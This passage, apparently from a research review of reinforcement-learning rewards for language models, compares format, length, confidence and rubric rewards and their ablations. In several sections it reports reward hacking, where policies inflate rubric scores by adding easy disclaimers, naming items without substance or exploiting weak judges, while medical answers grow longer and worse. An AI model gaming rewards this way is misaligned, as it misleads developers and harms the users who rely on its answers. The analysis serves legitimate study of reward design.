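The paper reports that training on format and length rewards together reaches more than 90% of the final score from correctness training on every model. By this measure, the 72-billion-parameter model reaches 87% before any reward training. Format rewards alone produce from less than half to all of the improvement that correctness training produces, and format and length rewards together produce at least 78% of it.

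Each score appears to come from a single run, and a few problems can noticeably change the average. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 1.1 points on the average. When the team trained the 7B model on a different set of 7,500 problems, the model rewarded for format and length averaged 3.6 points higher than the one rewarded for correctness (55.7 against 52.1). The two models tied on MATH500 and the correctness model was ahead on AMC, so the whole lead came from four AIME problems.

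### What the length reward adds

The length term pays most for responses of medium length. Let x be the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, and p the fraction at which the reward peaks, normally 0.5. The length reward is then

1 − (1 − x/p)² if x is at most p

1 − 2·((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x is greater than p

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A well-formatted response earns this on top of 1 point for format, so its total is 2 at the ideal length and 0 at the maximum. A malformed response never gets more than 0, and it gets less than 0 if it uses more than about 85% of the maximum length. The length reward is therefore conditioned on format rather than correctness.

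Adding a length reward raised the final score of all six models over the format reward alone, by 5.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.3 for the Llama model, but by only 0.1 for the largest Qwen model. This is plausibly because length still varies between rollouts after format has saturated, which gives the policy a remaining signal to learn from. That signal is useful only if length is related to correctness, which the reward does not guarantee.

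Response length fell during the first 30 steps under each of the three rewards. With correctness or format alone, it then stayed low apart from a brief rise. With the length term, it grew again between steps 30 and 100, by 14.0% on average in the final stages, while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Xin and colleagues interpret the extra length as a sign of deeper reasoning, citing more frequent use of words such as "verify" and "alternatively", especially on hard problems. But a model rewarded for longer responses will probably use more of these words whether or not they help. The team also found responses that kept switching approach or repeated themselves and never solved the problem.

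Other values of the peak gave similar scores: 56.5 at p = 0.4, 55.4 at 0.6 and 57.4 at 0.8, against 56.8 at 0.5. Extreme values failed. With p = 1, responses quickly grew to the length limit and were cut off, and with p = 0.1 they kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell. A simpler reward from earlier work kept the correctness term and added the length fraction directly to it, but 52.9% of responses were still being cut off by step 54.

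One control weakens the case for the length term. Replacing the smooth curve with two straight lines that have the same peak and end points lowered the score to 51.0, slightly below format alone. That is 5.8 points below the smooth version, but the paper concludes that the exact shape doesn't matter because the score is close to the correctness run's 53.0. Either the shape matters a good deal, or two runs with nearly the same reward can differ by that much. In the second case, the smooth curve's 3.8-point lead over correctness on the 7B model could be chance. Several smooth-curve runs scored between 55 and 57, which is some evidence that the improvement over format alone is real.

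The models trained without an answer check also improved on other tests. On three benchmarks that the team considers free of contamination (leakage of test problems into the pretraining data), the 7B model averaged 5.2 untrained, 14.6 with format, 16.3 with correctness and 18.8 with format and length. On a set of programming and science questions, correctness training raised the average only from 36.2 to 37.8, while format alone raised it to 42.7 and format with length to 47.5. Much of that last figure comes from one test of predicting what a program outputs, where the model scored 27.5 untrained, 20.9 with correctness and 57.6 with format and length. Such a large gain after training on mathematics alone looks more like a change in how the model presents its answers than a new skill in programming, though the team didn't test this.

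### Format rewards on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between format and correctness rewards in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch. As a control, they replaced the correctness reward with a format reward that gives 1 whenever the checking program can extract a final answer, right or wrong. They also trained with each reward on 1,209 problems.

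| Training | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Format, one problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correctness, one problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Format, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Correctness, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

When the model was trained on one problem, the format reward raised its MATH500 score by 29.4 points and its average score by 11.6. These gains were 7.4 and 5.8 points smaller than those from the correctness reward, or 80% and 67% as large. Training on 1,209 problems instead of one made almost no difference to the format-reward results, which makes sense if the model learns the same thing from that reward whatever the problem.

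Format training recovered much less of the gain from correctness training on hard problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 6.7% before training, 8.8% after format training and 15.4% after correctness training on the same single problem, so format training recovered about a quarter of the gain. Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these benchmarks, which slightly inflates every trained model's score compared with fresh tests. They sampled eight answers per AIME question, which reduces the noise from this small test.

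A correctness reward doesn't always teach much more than a format reward. The model could already do most of the sail problem and usually made its mistake only at the last step, the cube root of 2,048. Training with a correctness reward on that cube root alone gave an average of 30.0, 1.3 points above format training on the larger set. The value of a correctness term seems to depend on using a problem that requires some reasoning.

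### Finding answers, finishing them or reasoning better

Two common explanations for gains from format-only rewards are that the model learns to present answers it could already find, and that it learns to reason better. The results above suggest that the first explanation includes two different effects, learning to put a finished answer in the box and learning to reach an answer at all.

Moving existing answers into the box explains very little of the rise to 65.4% on MATH500 under the format reward. In the one-example study, a second language model judged whether each of the untrained model's responses contained the right answer anywhere. It accepted 35.8% of them, and the ordinary checker accepted 36.0%, so few if any right answers were outside the box before training.

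A better explanation is that the untrained model often fails to finish. About 40% of its responses to MATH500 ended in repetition and about 40% had no boxed answer, so these were probably mostly the same responses. The repetition rate was about 20% for the 7B model and only 2% for an instruction-tuned Llama model. Xin and colleagues also saw repetition in their runs, including strings of repeated boxes, but it had largely disappeared after 15 steps. Format training matched correctness training over the same period. The drop in repetition may also explain why responses became shorter in every run.

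The sampling method changes the apparent size of this effect. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B always chose the most probable next token, it scored 50.8% on MATH500, and format training raised this to 72.8%. With some randomness in the sampling, the untrained model scored 61.7% and the format-trained one 70.1%. The gain shrinks from 22.0 points to 8.4, probably because randomness helps a model escape loops.

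Accuracy divided by the share of responses in the right format gives accuracy among well-formatted responses, which separates finishing from reasoning. This assumes that the checker gives credit only to well-formatted responses. The figures below are for MATH500, and the correctness row for the 1.5B model comes from late in the one-problem run.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Right format (%) | Accuracy among well-formatted (%) |
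|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 36.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5B, format | 65.4 | 96 | 68 |
| 1.5B, correctness | 74.0 | 94 | 79 |
| 7B, untrained | 61.7 | 87.3 | 71 |
| 7B, format | 70.1 | 96.3 | 73 |
| 7B, correctness | 74.0 | 95.0 | 78 |

Most of the gain from format-only training comes from more responses reaching a proper answer. Correctness training increases the number of such responses just as much and also raises their accuracy. This breakdown is approximate, because the problems on which the untrained model fails to finish may be easier or harder than the rest. The small accuracy rises in the format rows could therefore reflect a change in which problems get answered or some real improvement in reasoning.

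Changes over the course of the one-problem correctness run support the same reading. In the first 60 steps, the share of boxed answers rose from 59.6% to 97.4% and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, accuracy rose further to 74.0%. The format can't account for this later gain, because the boxed share fell to 94.2% over the same steps and accuracy rose by a similar amount under the judge that ignored the box.

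Another commonly cited measurement, pass@64, counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts is right. The untrained 7B model solved 94.0% of MATH500 this way, and neither format nor correctness training raised that above 94.4%. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates knowledge the model already has. The result shows that right answers were within reach before training. But pass@64 doesn't separate better finishing from better reasoning, because it stays the same when a model goes from solving a problem once in 64 attempts to solving it in half of them, even though the model has become more useful. MATH500 also leaves little room for improvement above 94%. AIME leaves more, and the scores there were 63.3% untrained, 66.7% with format training and 73.3% with correctness training, though the last two differ by only two problems.

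Prompting is a cleaner test of what the model could do before training because it doesn't change the weights. Putting the sail problem and a worked solution before each question raised the untrained 1.5B model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 59.0% and the 7B model's from 51.0% to 75.4%. Much of what format training achieves is therefore possible without training. The choice of example matters, though. With an example from the model developers' own evaluation set, the 1.5B model scored 34.6%.

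Xin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given text. Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses, sampled afresh during training, gave 71.3% on MATH500, about the same as training with the format reward. Fine-tuning on reference solutions gave 51.3%, ten points below the model's score before this training. The gain seems to come more from selecting the model's own complete responses than from the method used to reinforce them.

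### Confidence in place of correctness

A model's confidence might be a better substitute for correctness than format is, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. This resembles the self-certainty reward of Joarder and colleagues. To check that the reward did more than improve the format of the answers, they also trained each model with a format reward alone. All six models had already been trained to follow instructions.

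| Model | GSM8K: untrained | format | confidence | MATH500: untrained | format | confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 39.3 | 49.2 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
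| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

Format training added between 0.3 and 3.9 points on MATH500, compared with 29 points for the base model in the one-example study. Model size made no consistent difference, but the starting point did, since a model with instruction training usually finishes its answers already. The largest gains from format training were on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 22.5% to 34.0%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.8% over five benchmarks with the format reward, the same as with a reward assigned at random.

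Confidence beat format in 25 of the 30 comparisons of model and benchmark, which suggests that the gains come from more than formatting. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the team trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, where the test questions were new, confidence beat format by more than one point only for Mistral-7B. Most of the other models had little room to improve there, so this doesn't show that the method fails on new questions. But it is unclear how much of the gain on the other benchmarks would carry over to questions the models hadn't trained on.

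A model trained on questions without their answers can still improve by settling on the answer it gives most often, if that answer is usually right. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.9% when rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its rollouts, close to the 57.7% it averaged when rewarded for confidence. Most of the difference came from the 30 AIME problems. Settling on a favoured answer raises accuracy in such cases but doesn't clearly improve reasoning. It also fails on questions where the favoured answer is wrong, and Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that an overconfident model could fail catastrophically. They didn't train a version with a correctness reward for comparison, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by leaving it out.

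Training a model to increase its entropy can also raise its accuracy. Wang and colleagues removed every reward and trained their 1.5B base model only to increase entropy. After 20 steps it scored 63.4% on MATH500, almost as high as with the format reward, although its average across six benchmarks was lower (25.0 against 29.2). With further training, its output became random and its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect the early gain came from fixing the format, perhaps because more varied output breaks up repetition. If so, a rise in this model's accuracy is weak evidence that a reward contains any information about correct answers.

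### Errors in the answer check

Corrupting the reference answers removes the correctness term gradually. The one-example study assigned random wrong answers to a share of the 1,209 training problems. With 60% wrong, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9 to 34.6. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2, still above the 28.7 from the format reward alone, even though only about 120 problems had a correct reference answer. Results with Proximal Policy Optimization were similar.

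Most wrong labels probably do little harm because the policy rarely produces the same wrong answer. Every rollout then scores 0, and the problem drops out of training. The experiments on the single sail problem fit this account. With the usual reference answer of 12.8, slightly off from the correct 12.7, MATH500 accuracy was 74.8%. With a very large number that the model never produced, it was 64.4%, close to the result for entropy alone. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave and could learn to repeat, it was 57.0%. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could produce was worse than giving no reward, though accuracy was still well above the untrained model's 36.0%.

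Plesner and colleagues studied a less artificial kind of error, the mistakes of the judge models behind rubric rewards. They screened 52 judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Three stronger models scored the results and provided the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines the share of a judge's "yes" verdicts that are correct with the share of deserved "yes" verdicts that it gives. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

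A judge's agreement with the reference only loosely predicted training results. On hard medical questions, 8-billion-parameter models trained with two Gemma judges, whose F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.76, both scored 0.34. Qwen3-8B got worse when trained on its own judgments of its responses, which had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with a judge whose F1 was 0.54 still improved the 8-billion-parameter model but left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting point.

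For this reason, the study doesn't give an error rate below which training is safe. Under GRPO, a judge that lowers every rollout's score in a group equally has no effect on training, while one that over-rewards something the policy can easily produce may steer the whole run. F1 doesn't distinguish between these errors. It is easier to set a limit for random errors. The team cites its earlier experiments on programming problems, where errors in up to 20% of test results, equally likely in either direction, left the final reward within about one point of clean training.

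The judge study has no controlled repeats, so small differences between judges could be chance. Its models all come from one family and have at most 8 billion parameters. It also concerns rubrics rather than answer keys. A wrong entry in an answer key usually denies reward to a correct answer and seldom rewards an incorrect one. Mathematics training may tolerate more errors for that reason, as the runs with 60% wrong labels suggest.

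## What drives training when there is no answer to check?

When developers train models on open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice or writing research reports, they usually make a rubric term the main reward and add auxiliary terms for format, citations or searching. Ablations can show whether the gains come from the rubric or the auxiliary terms. But a judge model assigns the rubric score, so researchers also have to test whether a higher score means a better answer.

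### Training with and without a citation reward

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and then write a long report with citations. The model first learned to imitate about 16,000 research sessions from stronger models. It then trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question.

The rubric changes during training. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each question from search results. At every step, a language model reads the policy's rollouts and proposes new criteria, which may reward a strength that the rubric missed or penalize a fault such as copying a source word for word. The training code discards new criteria on which all rollouts score the same. It keeps at most five of the rest, those with the largest standard deviation in score, because this within-group spread gives a reward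 its influence under GRPO.

Three auxiliary rewards accompany the rubric. The format reward gives 0.5 for answer tags, 0.3 for a tagged citation and 0.2 for a tagged search query. The search reward rises with the number of searches, up to three. The citation reward depends mostly on whether the cited passages are relevant and support the claims, and partly on whether the model retrieved them.

To test the citation term, the team saved the policy at step 650 and trained it from there to step 1,300 twice, once with the term and once without, keeping everything else the same. HealthBench covers medical conversations, ResearchQA and ScholarQA cover scientific questions, and DeepResearchBench covers general research reports.

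| Training after step 650 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

Dropping the term did no visible harm. The branch without it did slightly better, but each branch is a single run, so the difference could be chance.

Shao and colleagues credit the rubric with most of the model's gains. Besides the branch test, they point out that the format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little signal after that. They also found that keeping only the initial criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points on average, and that the gap widened over time. Both versions of the rubric beat random rewards. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test every combination of auxiliary terms.

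Like any late branch, this one leaves open what the citation term did before the split at step 650. The early effect of the format term is unknown too, since it may have taught the tags quickly and then saturated. (It may also have had little to teach, since the imitation stage used only correctly formatted sessions.)

The branches may also have been too short. In the main run, the team switched the citation reward off after step 650, partly because it slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The branches ended about 2,000 steps before the reward was switched back on.

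Other results suggest that the citation reward mattered early in training. ScholarQA averages four scores, two of which concern citations. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average by 16.0 points, 11.3 of which came from the two citation scores. The average had already risen 13.5 points by step 1,000.

The team also ran 500-step experiments with fixed rubrics and the citation reward on throughout. With one vague rubric shared by all questions, ScholarQA rose from 73.4 to 80.6, while the other three benchmarks fell by between 1.5 and 3.6 points. The citation reward is a likely cause of the difference, but the training data could also explain it, because these runs used only scientific questions like those in ScholarQA. Separating the two explanations would take a run with no citation reward from the start.

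The evidence that the rubric drives training is stronger later in the run. The HealthBench score rose from 42.2 at step 1,000 to 52.8 at the end, and the citation reward was off for about three quarters of that time.

### Judges with and without the rubric

A higher training reward didn't always mean a better model in this project. A version that skipped the imitation stage earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks.

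Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting closer to what the developer wanted. The judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models formed an independent panel. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker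 judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its own.

A stronger judge reduced the first problem but did not solve the second. When a panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with that judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the rubric-free comparison, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

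| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model won only on completeness, which is what the rubrics mostly reward. About 90% of their weight goes to inclusion criteria, which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% goes to avoidance criteria, which concern errors and unwanted content. Training raised the satisfaction rate from 27.6% to 42.5% on inclusion criteria and lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% on avoidance criteria. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

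The rubric-free ratings depend partly on the instructions to the judges. The prompt includes a conciseness rating and an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Its factual correctness scale counts errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer tends to score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims, they found that responses meeting more inclusion criteria contained more wrong claims, but in nearly the same proportion. The lower correctness rating therefore doesn't show that each claim became less reliable, though patients may still be worse off with more errors to read.

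The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 rather than 1.02. The paper links this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, in which avoidance criteria carry about 22% of the weight. This balance can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free rating, because the judges who gave that rating didn't see the criteria and the model hadn't trained on them. A more likely reason is that answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Each configuration had only one training run. The paper presents the link between inclusion criteria and lower quality as a correlation.

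### Is length the whole problem?

Conciseness fell more than any other quality, so length is the obvious possible explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by changing one feature of a medical rubric reward at a time, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained three times on each variant.

The study reports two HealthBench scores, both judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage uses criteria specific to each question and resembles the training reward. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. The judge's verdicts match physicians' verdicts almost as closely as physicians' verdicts match each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1).

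| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria in groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the usual weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

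In the shorter variant, halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness recovered by only 1.1 points. This is good evidence that verbosity isn't the whole problem, though it doesn't rule out length as a contributor. The trained model's answers had been about four times as long as the untrained model's, so they were still more than twice as long after the cut.

A comparison with ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, is more informative. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against roughly 7,000 for the shorter variant (calculated from the ratios above), but still scored almost 10 points higher on appropriateness.

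Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either. The reweighted variant tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized unnecessary tests, but it still added up separate verdicts on each criterion.

Grouping had a much larger effect. The experimenters sorted each checklist into two to five groups and gave reward for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. With the wording unchanged, this recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss.

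An invented example shows why grouping might help. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. The policy recommends fluids 90% of the time, suggests a follow-up visit 90% of the time, and makes the right decision about emergency care 10% of the time. Under a sum, a small improvement on any of the three adds the same reward, so there is no extra incentive to improve the hardest one. If the group gives a reward only when all three criteria are met, and they are independent, the expected reward is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. The gain from a small improvement on one criterion is then proportional to the product of the other two probabilities, which is 0.81 for the emergency decision and 0.09 for fluids, so the same improvement adds nine times as much reward on the emergency decision.

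The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, and a single overall score for the unchanged checklist did as well as ProRubric itself. None of the better variants rewards any criterion separately.

None of these variants came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The paper presents this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers fail most of the question-specific criteria. But ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset improved both appropriateness, to 66.3, and coverage. The fine-tuned model did lose 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 5.1 points on the science questions of GPQA.

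The size of the problem also depends on the task. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue on a smaller set of prompts, but rose by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric rewrites each group of criteria as a description of what a good answer achieves and adds a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In science, it recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2, so the wording seems to matter there as well as the way the criteria combine.

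Judging varied even more without a rubric. Two judge models compared answers from the untrained and trained models. The measure was how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, counting only consistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The medical result agrees with that of Mahmoud and colleagues. In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, so a result from one rubric-free judge should be confirmed with another. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so training on a rubric doesn't make answers worse in general.

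### Easy criteria and hard criteria

A rubric reward is usually a sum of many small rewards, so a few criteria can dominate it just as one term can dominate a mixed reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the rubric score changes. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore leave out the key advice, name one extra item and still score higher.

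The training results of Mahmoud and colleagues fit this pattern. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, are easy to add to almost any medical answer. They carry only 8.4% of the rubric weight, but the model's success on them rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements carry 49.4% of the weight, and success on them rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. Multiplying each rise by its weight shows that disclaimers account for about 2.9 points of the 13.5-point total increase, more than a fifth.

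Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, propose changing the weights as the policy learns. For each criterion they estimate a saturation P between 0 and 1. This is the average score of the rollouts on that criterion, with better rollouts counting for more, divided by the maximum score. The new weight is then proportional to

base weight × (1 − P)²

apart from a small constant that prevents a weight of exactly zero. The method rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Suppose fluency and an instruction to compare two products have equal base weights, with P = 0.9 for fluency and P = 0.4 for the comparison. The factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so fluency's share of the weight falls from 50% to about 3%.

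The judge, the rubric and the optimizer stay the same, so a comparison with fixed weights works as an ablation of the reweighting. On three models of different sizes, the best fixed weights averaged 43.5, 58.6 and 66.4 across six benchmarks, and the better version of Focal Reward averaged 45.7, 60.0 and 68.9. The paper reports a win in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but each comparison uses the better of two sets of starting weights. Comparing each reweighted run with the fixed run that had the same starting weights still gives 35 wins out of 36.

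Huang and colleagues also report that the reweighted models did better on the criteria that were hardest for the untrained model. They conclude from their ablations that the gains come from shifting weight during training towards criteria with room for improvement. That could explain why changing the weights in the medical study achieved so little, since the new weights stayed fixed however well the policy did on each criterion. But none of the six benchmarks isolates appropriateness, and the HealthBench score among them is closer to a measure of coverage, so it is unknown whether Focal Reward would have prevented the loss of appropriateness in the medical runs.

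Its experiments also complicate the case for grouping. Two of the alternatives tested limit how far strong criteria can make up for weak ones. One lets hard rules override the total, and the other emphasizes the lowest-scoring criterion. Both averaged about 3 to 5 points below the best fixed weights. Limiting compensation between criteria therefore doesn't necessarily improve a model, and the method used to limit it seems to matter.

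Focal Reward and the rubric in *DR Tulu* both reduce the influence of saturated criteria, but they treat a criterion that no rollout meets differently. *DR Tulu* discards it if it is newly proposed, because its scores don't vary. Focal Reward gives it the largest increase in weight, which has little effect until the scores start to differ. The extra weight then helps if one rollout has begun to meet the criterion, but it amplifies noise if the judge's scores differ only by chance.

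## What happens when a rubric term is removed or reweighted beside a correctness check?

Developers can train without a rubric when a program can check the final answer. They add a rubric term because a correctness term gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful solution. In most experiments, leaving out the rubric term lowers accuracy by only one or two points. The quality of the reasoning declines more. Removing a rubric lowered accuracy most in a search agent, by about 8 points.

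### A search agent at four rubric weights

Zhang and colleagues trained their web-search agent at four different rubric weights. Their reward can be rearranged as

reward = correctness × (1 − α + α × relative rubric score)

A wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets between 1 − α and 1. The relative rubric score is the share of facts that the rollout established, divided by the highest share in its group. The score therefore compares a rollout with the best attempt at the same question, which may be incomplete.

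A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first learned to imitate 832 search sessions from a stronger model, then trained with eight rollouts per question. The table gives its accuracy on four sets of hard search questions. In each attempt, the model could take in up to 128,000 tokens of context, including web pages.

| Training after the imitation stage | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
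|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| α = 0 (correctness only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

Removing the rubric lowered performance by 8 points on average and left the agent slightly worse than it was before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.1 recovered about a quarter of that drop, and a weight of 0.5 recovered about half.

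Training rollouts were limited to 64,000 tokens. In tests at that length, correctness-only training raised the agent's average score from 22.8 to 27.8. Doubling the context then added less than a point, whereas it had added 7.5 points before reinforcement learning, so the agent had lost most of its ability to use a longer context. When training also used the rubric, the average was 32.8 at 64,000 tokens and 36.6 at twice that length.

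A 30-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. At 128,000 tokens, it averaged 37.6 before reinforcement learning, 37.0 after correctness-only training and 43.0 after training with the rubric. The rubric version scored higher than the correctness-only version in all 16 comparisons (two models, two context lengths and four benchmarks), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The best weight is less certain because each weight was tested in only one run, on the smaller model. If the team chose 0.3 using these same scores, that selection partly explains its lead.

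The agents also searched differently. Tool calls per rollout fell at the start of training under both rewards, as the agents learned to avoid running out of space. Calls then rose for the rest of training with the rubric, but rose only slightly and fell again without it. Zhang and colleagues found that the correctness-only agent often settled on an answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others.

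They also compared the 30-billion-parameter agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them had answered correctly, each containing about ten facts. The agent cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after correctness-only training and 4.3 with the rubric. It used cited evidence to connect 4.5, 4.0 and 5.2 facts to the answer, respectively. The rise with the rubric is unsurprising because that agent was trained on this measure. The fall under correctness-only training is more informative, because that reward did not penalize citing evidence.

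The habit carried over to tasks without a single right answer. On DeepResearch Bench, where a judge model scores long research reports, removing the rubric lowered the overall score from 37.5 to 34.8 for the smaller model and from 42.0 to 39.3 for the larger one. For the larger model, insight and comprehensiveness fell by about 4 points each, while instruction following fell by less than 1.

### How a rubric can work against right answers

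Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high rubric weight distracts the agent from finding the right answer. This could happen through the advantage formula. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are right, six of those have the full relative rubric score, and the seventh has half of it. The seventh rollout's advantage is +0.25 at a rubric weight of α = 0.1, −0.02 at 0.3 and −0.28 at 0.5. At the highest weight, the update discourages a correct answer because it was less well supported by evidence than the other correct answers.

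In a group where every rollout is right, α cancels out, as Wang's λ did, so such groups gave the runs at 0.1 and 0.3 the same training signal. If the 5.8-point gap between the two runs is real, it must come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

Rewarding wrong answers for their rubric scores was worse than using no rubric (27.1 against 28.7). For example, in a group of eight rollouts, one might be right and fully supported, two might be wrong but have the full rubric score, and five might run out of space and get 0. At a rubric weight of 0.3, the two wrong answers earn 0.3 each, which is above the group average of 0.2, so the update makes them more likely. Zhang and colleagues say that groups with few right answers or many overlong rollouts are common early in training. Giving rubric rewards only to correct answers prevents this, but the agent then learns nothing when all its answers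 are wrong.

A wrong answer can score well on this rubric because the judge doesn't compare the names in the response with the true ones, and the facts only have to connect to the agent's own answer. An earlier method, E-GRPO, also rewards wrong answers, but only for naming people or things that are part of the true solution. In the same tests, its average score was 0.8 to 1.9 points above that of correctness-only training in three of four comparisons and about 2 points below in the fourth. Partial credit for wrong answers seems less harmful when it depends on real progress towards the right answer.

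The rubric's strictness also mattered. When the rubric no longer required each fact to connect to the final answer, the 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 31.9, losing more than half of the rubric's benefit. The agent learned to find people or things that fit individual facts but had nothing to do with the answer. It averaged 34.3 when the judge assessed the facts without first checking that the response named everyone and everything involved.

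### When the reasoning has to agree with the answer

A model rewarded only for correct answers can write reasoning that leads to one answer and then give another. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a model that solves image-based problems. Standard accuracy counts every correct final answer. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if a judge model, which doesn't see the reference answer, finds that the reasoning leads to it.

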